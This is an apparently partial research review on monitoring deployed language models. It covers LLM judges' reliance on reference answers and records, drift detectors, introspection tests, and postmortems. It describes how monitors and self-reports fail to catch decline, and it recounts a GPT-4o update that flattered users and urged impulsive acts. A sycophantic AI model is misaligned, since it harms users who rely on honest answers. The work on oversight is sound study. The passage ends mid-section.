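In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) simulated changes to well-known facts and asked three judges whether each new claim was true. Shown the claim alone, the judges accepted 5% or 6% of these updates. With three differently worded news reports, they accepted 28% to 53%, but they also accepted 25% to 51% of deliberate lies about the same kind of fact. Because the updates were simulated, the judges couldn't have found out which claims were real. The experiment therefore measures how strongly judges resist a new fact, but doesn't show whether they could confirm a real one by research.

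A model's own beliefs don't help separate lies from genuine updates. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) measured how strongly a claim contradicts what a small model already believes. This score distinguished lies about known facts from true facts that were new to the model with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.83, but its AUROC for distinguishing lies from genuine updates was 0.53, close to guessing.

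### Judges that reject the reference answer

The usual remedy is to give the judge a reference answer and ask only whether the model's answer matches it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow this instruction by replacing the reference answers to about 3,450 questions from four datasets with wrong ones. A random swap uses another answer of the same type from the same dataset, while a plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer supplied by GPT-5. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the random swap replaced Gianluigi Buffon with someone unconnected to football, and the plausible swap replaced him with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

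Each question also came with two one-sentence answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the swapped one. The judge received every combination of reference and answer, and had to accept an answer if it matched the reference supplied. A judge that follows the reference gets every combination right, while one that relies entirely on its own knowledge does well with the original references and gets everything wrong with the swapped ones.

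The table gives the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, when Lee and colleagues swapped the references. SciQ is a set of science questions, and FreshQA includes many questions whose answers change.

| Judge | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | FreshQA, random | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 26.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 | 16.4 | 24.8 | 4.4 |
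| Qwen3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 28.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 | 3.8 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The last column is closest to real monitoring, because a new governor or football coach is usually a plausible replacement. None of the 13 judges lost more than 8.4 points there, so the large losses from random swaps exaggerate the problem for a monitor. But in that column, GPT-4o was much more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept an outdated one. It rejected 99% of the answers that matched the old reference but accepted only 80% of those that matched the new one, compared with 97% before the swap. A monitor using GPT-4o this way could make a fully up-to-date model look considerably worse on facts that had changed.

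Lee and colleagues then picked questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The loss almost vanished. They conclude that judges can compare an answer with a reference, and fail mainly when the reference contradicts what the judges learned in training.

This is good evidence that the judges understood the task, but it fits the explanation less well than it seems to. On these questions the original reference contradicted the judge's answer, so accuracy should have been lower with the original references than with the swapped ones, but it was about the same. Perhaps the judges got these questions wrong mostly because they knew little about them, and so held no strong belief about the answer. In that case, accuracy depends on how firmly a judge holds its belief, as other results also suggest. Losses were smaller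 on fast-changing facts than on facts that never change, probably because models learn fast-changing facts less firmly.

GPT-4o's written reasoning also supports the idea that it relies on its own knowledge over the reference. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases where asking for reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge had overridden the reference. In one, both the reference and the answer gave Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge wrote that it should be Shere Khan and marked the answer incorrect.

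Those cases all came from random swaps. With plausible swaps on FreshQA, asking GPT-4o for reasoning cut its loss from 8.4 points to 2.1, while a firm instruction to use only the reference cut it to 7.4. Reasoning looks like the better remedy for real changes of fact, though neither method removed the loss completely.

### Do stronger judges follow the reference better?

Lee and colleagues say that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem, and they seem to be right about size alone. With random swaps, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 lost more than the 7-billion version on three of the four datasets. But some newer judges are clearly less affected. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost far less than the ordinary one.

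In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) suggest that stronger models could make the problem worse. Their direct evidence about judges comes from comparing GPT-4o with human graders on 50 examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans and 0.90 between the humans. In one disagreement, GPT-4o marked an answer wrong because its advice was dangerous, although the answer correctly repeated a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache.

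The claim about stronger models rests on Sun and colleagues' test of GPT-5.2, which had the model answer questions rather than judge answers. Told to ignore a passage and use only its memory, GPT-5.2 got 89% right when the passage agreed with its memory and 34% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. It trusted the supplied text too much, which is the opposite of GPT-4o's failure. When told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 also had trouble setting its memory aside, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower for implausible passages than for ones that agreed with its memory. Lee and colleagues' test of GPT-5 is better evidence about judging because it measured judging directly.

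### A test on replaced internet standards

Following a reference answer helps a judge only if that answer is current. *When Benchmarks Age* found that 24% to 64% of the time-sensitive questions in the benchmarks it checked had outdated reference answers by July 2025. This penalises newer models most because they give more up-to-date answers.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested how judges perform with an incomplete record. They used RFCs, the numbered documents that set out technical standards for the internet. The publisher's index lists which RFC replaced which, so the correct answers are known without human labelling. For example, RFC 6312, on mobile networks, came out in July 2011, and RFC 6342 replaced it a month later under the same title.

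Shah and colleagues chose 48 cases in which one document had replaced another. For each case, they wrote a question asking which document specifies a topic on a given date, and an answer citing the replaced document. The judge had to decide whether the answer was valid. They gave it the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but not the sentences announcing the replacement, so it usually had to infer from the texts that one had replaced the other.

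A judge could score well by objecting to every old document, so each outdated answer came with three correct ones:

| Answer under review | Correct verdict | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the old document after its replacement | Outdated | Missing an outdated citation |
| Cites the new document on the same date | Valid | Objecting to current documents |
| Cites the old document before its replacement | Valid | Ignoring the date |
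| Cites an older document that a newer one updated but didn't replace | Valid | Treating every update as a replacement |

In a pilot, the date check revealed that Qwen 2.5 32B was flagging old documents regardless of the date. The model caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, about as many as the leading commercial models, but it also objected to 43 of the 48 citations that were valid on their date. The four judges in the main test almost never made this mistake. Shah and colleagues also counted an outdated citation as caught only if the judge's reason was that the document had been replaced, since a judge can reject an outdated answer for an unrelated and mistaken reason.

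When the prompt included the cited document's status from the correct record, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 caught all 48 outdated citations. Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open model, caught 47.

### When the record has gaps

Shah and colleagues then randomly deleted half of the replacements from the record, so for those 24 it listed the replaced document as still in force. The judges had the same two texts as before, so they could still have worked out the truth. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

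| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record as an unverified note | Record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges caught fewer outdated answers with the incomplete record than with no record, and none caught any that it had missed without the record. The same happened when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half of the record, which shared 12 replacements with the first. The drop is therefore unlikely to be due to which entries they deleted, but the two halves together cover only 36 replacements, too few to rank the judges.

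The judges also passed nearly all the missed citations without comment, including all 23 that Gemini missed. When the prompt offered a way to report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. A reported conflict would at least show a person which answers to check, even if the judge didn't identify the replacement.

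The wording "no replacement recorded" is true even when the record has a gap, but using it helped judges catch few of the outdated answers they had missed because of such gaps. A gap can therefore mislead a judge even when every statement in the record is true.

### Warnings bring back false alarms

For the three commercial judges, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude, a warning that the record omitted some replacements worked much better, as did labelling the record's entry as an unverified note from an automated tagger. Both restored most or all of the catches these judges had lost, although Claude had lost too few for its recovery to be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma recovered at most five of its lost catches.

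But the false alarms also returned. The next table shows how many of the 48 valid citations of updated documents each judge wrongly flagged.

| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record as an unverified note | Record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The commercial judges seem to have largely stopped using the record and gone back to the texts, even though the record was right about all of these documents and the warning mentioned only missing replacements. A judge that weighed the evidence case by case might have used the warning to catch more replacements without flagging so many updates.

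The judges also use the texts less well than the totals suggest. All the updates they wrongly flagged had nearly the same title as the newer document. When a replacement's title clearly differed from the original's, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of 15, Gemini 11, Claude 7 and Gemma 2. The judges may have relied partly on how similar the two documents looked. That works fairly well for RFCs, which often keep their predecessor's title and much of its abstract, but a contract amendment may look nothing like the contract it changes.

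A few of the false alarms are debatable. All four judges flagged an older document after a newer one introduced version 1 of the same protocol. The publisher still lists the older document as in force, but someone asking which to use might well prefer the newer one.

### Why judges override one source and defer to another

Lee and colleagues found that judges wrongly rejected a reference, while Shah and colleagues found that judges followed a record they should have questioned. Both results can be true because the tasks differ in ways that affect which source a judge trusts.

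In the swapped-reference test, the supplied answer often contradicted something the judge could easily recall, and sometimes it was absurd. But a record that lists a technical document as in force is believable, and most judges probably can't reliably recall whether RFC 6342 replaced RFC 6312. In Lee and colleagues' results, judges followed believable references far more often than absurd ones. In *Task Matters*, plausible passages likewise misled GPT-5.2 much more than implausible ones.

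The judges also had to do different amounts of work to disagree. Recalling Shere Khan takes no effort, but noticing a missing replacement requires comparing two abstracts and inferring that one document replaced the other. Accepting the record avoids that work, and is reasonable when nothing in the prompt suggests that the record is incomplete.

The choice of judges may also explain part of the difference. In the swapped-reference test, the largest losses came from older models or models that don't reason before answering, while GPT-5 lost very little. Shah and colleagues' commercial judges are more recent. Newer models may follow supplied information more closely, which helps or hurts depending on whether that information is correct. Nobody has given the same judges both tests, so we can't separate the effect of the models from that of the tasks.

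Judges also differ in how they respond to information about their sources. When Metales and colleagues told judges that three identical news reports all came from one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from accepting 76% of false claims about invented people to accepting none. The smaller phi4 barely changed, going from 90% to 82%, much like Gemma in the RFC test. It makes sense to test a warning on the judge that will receive it before relying on it.

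### When a lookup does better than a judge

If a complete record exists and each answer cites its source by number, a few lines of ordinary software can identify the outdated answers. Looking up each citation in the correct RFC record catches all 48 outdated ones and raises no false alarms. None of the four judges did better, they cost more to run, and Claude still wrongly flagged four updates. A test that gives the judge a correct record is therefore weak evidence of the judge's ability.

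A judge becomes useful where the record has gaps, provided that the record doesn't influence it. A monitor could look up every citation first, then send those that pass to a judge that sees only the texts. Shah and colleagues didn't test this combination, but their counts show how many of the 48 outdated citations it would have caught with the incomplete record:

| Judge | Lookup alone | Judge with the incomplete record | Judge with texts only | Lookup, then judge with texts only |
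|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24 | 33 | 46 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 25 | 43 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 | 33 | 37 | 41 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 24 | 23 | 31 | 37 |

The combination catches the most outdated citations with every judge, but it raises the same false alarms as the texts-only judge. These could easily outnumber the outdated citations it catches. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 answers cite a replaced document, and 200 cite one that has been updated but not replaced. At GPT-5.5's rates, the combination would catch nearly all 20 but wrongly flag about 33 of the 200. A person would have to check the flagged answers, and could add any confirmed replacements to the record so that the lookup catches them next time.

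Many subjects have no publisher's index, and using a language model to build a record introduces errors. Shah and colleagues first tried their test on Indian rooftop-solar rules, using a record of changes that an AI system had extracted from the documents. Two of the researchers checked 34 of the record's links and found that five were not changes. The team didn't measure how many real changes the system had missed.

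Free-text answers need a judge even when the record is complete, because a simple lookup would miss some correct answers that are worded differently. The judge's task can still be narrow. In *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), which tests models on changing customs rules in Bangladesh, three judges answer fixed yes-or-no questions about each answer and a program computes the score. Pęzik and colleagues had their judge rate both whether an answer was true and whether it matched the reference, but used only the reference-match rating as their main score.

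Judges can do well on questions about changes that happened after the cutoff. *BlindToChange* (2026) tests models on deaths and changes of office-holder that happened after every tested model's cutoff. Its judge rarely disagreed with a person who applied the same written criteria. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a test on changing laws, a judge's agreement with a legal expert was highest on amendments made after the cutoff (kappa 0.82) and lowest on questions about the law before an amendment (0.70).

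A team can measure how much its judge adds to a simple lookup of recorded changes by deleting some known changes from the record and checking whether the judge still catches them. If it catches none, it adds nothing in those cases, and the monitor can detect only changes that someone has already recorded.

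## Can a model notice its own decline?

Language models rarely notice when their performance declines, so a model's report that nothing is wrong is weak evidence that it is still performing well. A model can stay confident while its accuracy falls, and it can repeat the same wrong answer consistently. Its internal activity often clearly shows that it has changed, but current models mostly don't use this information when asked about a change.

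A monitor can collect three kinds of signal from the model itself. The first is confidence, or how sure the model is of an answer. The monitor can ask the model for this ("90% sure") or compute it from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The second is agreement, or how often the model repeats an answer when it gets the same question several times. The third is the model's reports on its internal state, such as whether anyone has modified it.

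### From confidence to an accuracy estimate

If a model were perfectly calibrated, the answers it gave with 80% confidence would be right 80% of the time, and its average confidence would equal its accuracy. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models are well calibrated about what they know. But *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model calibrated on one kind of data often isn't calibrated on another. The paper's method, average thresholded confidence, uses a set of labelled questions to correct for this.

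Here is an invented example with ten old questions, which have an answer key, and ten new ones, which don't.

| Questions | Confidence in each answer (%) | Average confidence | Answers above 75% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 99, 98, 97, 95, 93, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60 | 87% | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| New | 98, 96, 92, 88, 81, 78, 74, 70, 66, 57 | 80% | 6 of 10 | unknown |

The model got eight of the old questions right, so the monitor picks a threshold that eight of the old confidence values exceed, such as 75%. Only six of the new values exceed it, so the estimated accuracy on the new questions is 60%. Average confidence would have given an estimate of 80%. The threshold estimate is correct as long as there are as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it, so the threshold doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones.

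Garg and colleagues tested this on image and text classifiers. The table gives each estimate's average error in percentage points, for a version of the method that measures confidence by how concentrated the model's probabilities are.

| New data | Average confidence | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet pictures from other sources | 6.0 | 0.8 |
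| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Unfamiliar subtypes of living things | 26.1 | 11.4 |

The method is a clear improvement, but its estimates can still be far off when the new data contain things the model never saw in training. Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can work in every case, because the old labels and the new inputs don't determine the new accuracy unless we assume something about how the right answers relate to the inputs.

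Knowledge drift also breaks the usual assumption here. If a fifth of a model's correct answers go out of date, its accuracy falls from 80% to 64%, but its confidence values and the accuracy estimate stay the same.

A change in the model causes a different problem. Garg and colleagues keep the model fixed and vary the data, so their threshold applies only to that model. After an update, a confidence of 75% may not mean the same chance of being right. The monitor then has to reset the threshold by running the new model on the labelled questions, which already measures whether the model got worse on them.

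### Agreement among repeated answers

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answer pairs that match. If a model answers 12, 12 and 15, one of the three pairs matches, so the agreement is 1/3.

Free-text answers can mean the same thing in different words. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect invented answers, therefore groups the answers by meaning first. If a share p of the answers falls into each group, the semantic entropy is

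−Σ p ln p,

summed over the groups. It is 0 if ten answers all mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.3 if all ten differ. A high value is a sign that the model is unsure. But if the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy is 0, just as it is for a correct answer.

### Accuracy and agreement over 100 turns

The long conversations Şenol used to study accuracy are also a good test of whether these signals fall when accuracy does. In each of the 100 turns, the user reports some events and asks a question. For example, warehouse B receives 40 crates of a part, and the model must work out how many the warehouse now holds. The other subjects are budgets, laboratory containers and project milestones. A program keeps the true record, so every turn has an exact answer.

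Accuracy could also fall because the questions got harder as the conversation went on, so Şenol graded them on a 12-level scale and matched the levels to each model's ability beforehand. The difficulty stayed constant in 12 of each model's 30 conversations and changed at scheduled turns in the other 18.

Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, even in conversations where the questions stayed easy. After turn 20 in those conversations, the model's accuracy was 0.10 to 0.14 when it got the full transcript and 0.82 to 0.86 when it got a correct summary instead.

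Şenol collected a full set of repeated answers only for GPT-4o-mini, with three per turn. The table compares the model's first five turns with its last twenty.

| GPT-4o-mini with the full transcript | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence (few contradictions between steps) | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of wording between repeated answers | 0.94 | 0.98 |

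The model's agreement with itself rose between turns 6 and 15, while its accuracy halved. By the end, it was wrong more than 90% of the time but still agreed with itself on most comparisons.

Şenol's explanation is that a model can reason consistently from a wrong starting point. If it miscounts the crates at turn 7, the mistake stays in the transcript, and later answers can all build on the wrong total. The 100-turn experiment can't confirm this, because the summary simultaneously shortened the text, removed the model's own replies and supplied the correct state.

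A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of a model's own earlier replies. Three models attempted 48 maths problems revealed in pieces, with or without those replies in view. Keeping the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's fell by 10 points, which could be due to chance. Agreement, coherence and similarity of wording before the final turn didn't predict which problems would fail, although Şenol could measure agreement on only 29 of the 48.

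Şenol didn't compute semantic entropy, but it probably wouldn't have changed the result for GPT-4o-mini. Three numerical answers can only be all the same, two the same or all different, and semantic entropy ranks these patterns in the same order as the measure Şenol used. Sampling more answers might reveal more. The study also didn't test confidence computed from token probabilities, because it didn't collect them.

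### Why the detectors gave no early warning

Şenol ran CUSUM and four other standard detectors on these signals, aiming for at most 5% false alarms. To count as an early warning, an alarm had to come before one based on accuracy itself, and do so across models. No signal or detector met this standard.

Part of the problem was that the collapse began at the first turn, so the detectors had no healthy period to compare it with. The conversations meant to define normal behaviour were collapsing too. In most setups, no threshold for the accuracy detector met the false-alarm target.

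Giving the models a correct summary removed the collapse and left only the scheduled changes in difficulty. Even then, a CUSUM on accuracy caught 6 of 18 changes for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. A rule based on coherence caught 11 for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations where nothing had changed. Detection also suffered because the monitor couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, and some changes came at turn 34.

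Şenol later removed that delay. The accuracy detector then caught 13 to 15 of the 18 changes per model, though it raised false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged Llama conversations. The coherence detector caught only 5 to 8. In the 14 conversations where both raised an alarm, the coherence detector was earlier in four.

A single conversation also contains too few answers. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, a window of 20 answers can detect a fall from 80% accuracy only if it is at least 24 points. That is for one check, and checking at every turn from 34 to 100 raises it to 38 points. Şenol's simulations of the actual detectors were less favourable still:

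| Conversations pooled at each turn | Smallest fall detected 80% of the time within 33 turns |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 50 points |
| 6 | 20 points |
| 18 | 10 points |

The scheduled changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points, so low statistical power explains why even a monitor with the answer key would miss many of them in a single conversation. The initial collapse was about 50 points, too large for low power to explain why the detectors missed it. They had no healthy baseline for comparison, and the signals that work without an answer key barely changed or changed in the wrong direction. Pooling more conversations would measure GPT-4o-mini's agreement more precisely, but an agreement of 0.64 would still be a very poor indicator of an accuracy of 0.08.

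Pooling conversations looks promising for monitors that have an answer key. In pools of six, a CUSUM on accuracy detected all three patterns of scheduled change in both Llama and Gemma. It also raised a false alarm in one of the four unchanged groups, but four groups are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

The three models in the 100-turn study are old by the standards of late 2026. Şenol left out the stronger Gemma 4 31B because even the hardest questions were too easy for it. Newer models may therefore stay accurate for much longer on tasks like these. We don't know whether their answers would also stay consistent once the models started to fail.

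### Asking a model about its internal state

A model's report about itself may sound plausible but have no connection to what is happening inside the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this by altering the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models and checking whether their reports changed.

Lindsey recorded a model's activity when someone asked about a word such as "dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern representing the concept. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before writing the word, because after writing the word it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

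Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the most favourable strength and position in the network. None of the released models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, though 100 trials can only rule out rates above about 3%. Some unreleased versions, trained to avoid refusing requests, often raised false alarms.

A monitor usually doesn't know what kind of fault to ask about. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Only 2 of the 50 answers from trials with an injection suggested that the model had recognised the injection. Opus 4.1 also had more trouble noticing random patterns, which may resemble an accidental fault more closely than a concept does. It noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a higher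 strength.

The wording of the prompt can greatly affect how often a model reports changes to its internal activity. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reported 0.3% of injections by default. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model's internal activity contained clear signs of the injection even when it denied one, but these signs faded in the last layers before the output. An update that changes how a model responds to such prompts could therefore change its reports even if its ability to detect injections stayed the same.

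Detection also depends on which concept researchers inject. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), 242 of 500 concepts had a detection rate of at least 32%. The two open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) raised no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials, but they often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept. Such a report could still warn that something is wrong, but it would not reliably identify the cause.

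Results are less encouraging when a model's written reasoning is tampered with. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) reports that models detected changes with only modest accuracy, and only when the prompt warned them that someone might have changed the text. They were no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's, so they seem to have been looking for odd text in general. Yes-or-no questions are also a problem because models tend to answer yes. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* avoids this by altering a model's answer and checking whether the model reacts without being asked.

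These tests all involve a brief disturbance during a conversation, whereas a decline usually comes from a lasting change to the weights or the software. Betley, Bao and colleagues report in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe lasting changes in their behaviour. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) finds that this ability is domain-specific. Describing a habit is also easier than recognising that it is new. A model could correctly describe itself as risk-taking without any evidence that it was cautious last month.

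### Compressed models asked whether they had changed

*Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) tests whether models can tell that they have been compressed. Anosognosia is a neurological condition in which patients don't recognise their own impairments. The team compressed four open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters from 16-bit weights to 8-bit or 4-bit ones. They asked each version whether it had been modified internally, whether its weights were compressed, and how many bits its weights used, with 240 variations of each question.

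The 8-bit versions answered much as the originals did. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported compression more often, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and the results varied widely between compression methods. Showing a model one of its own earlier answers didn't help.

Compression often caused little decline for a model to notice. Compressing to 8 bits with the main method changed scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam, by at most 0.2 points. But one crude 4-bit method lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 43 points, and that model's reports, averaged over the compression methods, still hardly changed.

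Izawa and colleagues then found that compression left traces in the models' internal activity, even though the models didn't report it. A simple classifier that sorted the versions by the text they wrote was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A classifier that used their internal activity was right nearly 100% of the time from the first compressed layer through the middle of the network, and more than 80% of the time in the last third.

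Training closed this gap, but only for familiar cases. The team trained one small add-on to the weights, shared by the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. All three received identical prompts, so only their internal activity could reveal the right answer. The versions soon reported their number of bits correctly every time, while a control with three identical copies stayed at chance.

The add-on failed on compression methods that weren't in its training. It labelled every 8-bit version as 16-bit, and even changing a setting within the original method sharply lowered its accuracy. The training also made the uncompressed models more likely to falsely report a modification.

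Models were better at telling the versions apart when they could compare answers. After a different round of training, models that saw answers from all three versions side by side picked out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time, although they confused the 8-bit and 16-bit ones. When given a single answer to classify, they were right only 35% to 39% of the time.

These models are all fairly small, and they answered without reasoning first. No one seems to have run a comparable test by asking a fine-tuned model, or one running on faulty software, whether it has changed.

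### Can a changed model vouch for itself?

One argument against having a model certify its own performance is that the same weights produce both its answers and its report on them. A fault that damages the answers can damage the report too. An update could also train the model to report that nothing has changed.

This is a good reason not to rely on the report, but it doesn't make self-detection impossible. Izawa and colleagues' compressed models could report their own compression after training, even though compression had altered most of the weights that produced the report. They could because the add-on had learned from examples of both the original and the compressed versions, whereas an ordinary model has no record of how it used to be.

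In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour. When the researchers then changed that behaviour, the models' predictions changed with it. A model might correctly predict in March that it will refuse a certain request, and in June that it will comply, but neither prediction would show that its behaviour had changed. A monitor that stored the March prediction would detect the change immediately by comparing the two.

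*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training models to predict their own behaviour also shifted that behaviour, so a monitor should take its baseline after this training.

Even a fairly good self-report would provide little reassurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has changed, and it detects real changes 20% of the time with a 3% false-alarm rate. A report of no change lowers that chance only to about 8%, while a report of a change raises it to about 43%. Such a report could justify further tests, but it can't replace them. The detection and false-alarm rates are generous, because they come from Lindsey's injected concepts, not from real updates.

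A stored baseline of the model's earlier answers supplies the missing record. Ordinary software can compare these with new answers to the same questions, and a change in the model can't alter the stored answers or the software. Anyone who has the weights can also compute a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, though this won't reveal a fault in the software that runs the model. Izawa and colleagues suggest having a model memorise a fingerprint of its uncompressed state, but they haven't tested this. It seems safer to keep the fingerprint outside the model, where an update can't overwrite it.

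A separate copy of the model can also investigate what went wrong. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with very large random values. An undamaged copy then examined the damaged copy's weights, ran tests and found a value 1,397 times the typical size in the right matrix. After it limited the extreme values, the damaged copy's accuracy on new maths problems rose from 0% to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original model. If it had changed only the matrix it had identified, accuracy would have reached 55%.

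In this experiment, the undamaged copy examined the damaged model, so the damaged model did not diagnose itself. Fan and colleagues told the copy that some values were corrupt and gave it graded answers, so it had to locate the fault, not discover that there was one. The smaller 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions failed at the same task, submitting repairs even though their own tests had shown 0% accuracy. A reference copy therefore also has to be capable enough to act on the evidence.

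A copy of a model has the same outdated facts and makes the same mistakes as the original, so comparing the two reveals what has changed since the copy was made but not the problems they share. Customers of a closed model can't keep a copy and have to rely on stored answers.

A model's weights don't change during a long conversation, so a fresh run of the same model without the transcript can serve as a reference. Şenol tried a limited version of this on the maths problems by measuring how often the model with its earlier replies held back from answering when a fresh run was ready to answer. This measure predicted whether the model would still be holding back at the end with an AUROC of only 0.63, and it mostly picked up delays that had already happened. Comparing the answers themselves might work better, but nobody has tested that in the 100-turn conversations. The fresh run would need a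 correct summary of the conversation so far, and a team that keeps one can often check the original answers against it directly.

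## Have automated monitors caught real declines in deployed models?

Automated tests have caught at least one real decline in a live product, but people noticed first in most of the incidents that developers have publicly explained. The best evidence comes from reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published after users complained. Unlike outsiders, a developer can look up what it changed and when, but it also chooses which incidents to write about. The table lists the changes described in three of these reports.

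| Change | Dates | Who noticed first | Automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o became flattering | 24–29 April 2025 | Expert testers, before launch | Looked good |
| Some Claude requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August – 18 September 2025 | Users | Missed it |
| Stray characters appeared in Claude's answers | 25 August – 2 September 2025 | Users | Missed it |
| Claude sometimes dropped the likeliest token | Late August – 12 September 2025 | Users | Missed it |
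| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March – 7 April 2026 | Users | Showed a slight decline before launch |
| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April 2026 | Users | Missed it |
| Claude Code had to keep its replies short | 16–20 April 2026 | Possibly Anthropic's tests | Missed it, then found it |

### A flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

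OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a new version of its model before launch. Results generally looked good on test questions covering maths, programming, chat and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their responses with other users', and users seemed to like the model. Some experts who tried it by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded positively. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were working on related problems.

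The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI thinks several changes together caused it, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also relied on users' ratings and preferences, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well on it. A judge that shares a model's mistakes is similarly badly suited to finding them.

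OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The team changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday began reverting to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the evidence came from automated signals and how much from complaints.

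Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good, and to announcing subtle updates in advance, which it hadn't done this time. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it recurs, but the next fault may involve a trait that nobody has thought to measure.

### Three faults on Claude's servers

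*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains the company's incident of August and September 2025, which had three overlapping causes, all in the software and settings that run its models.

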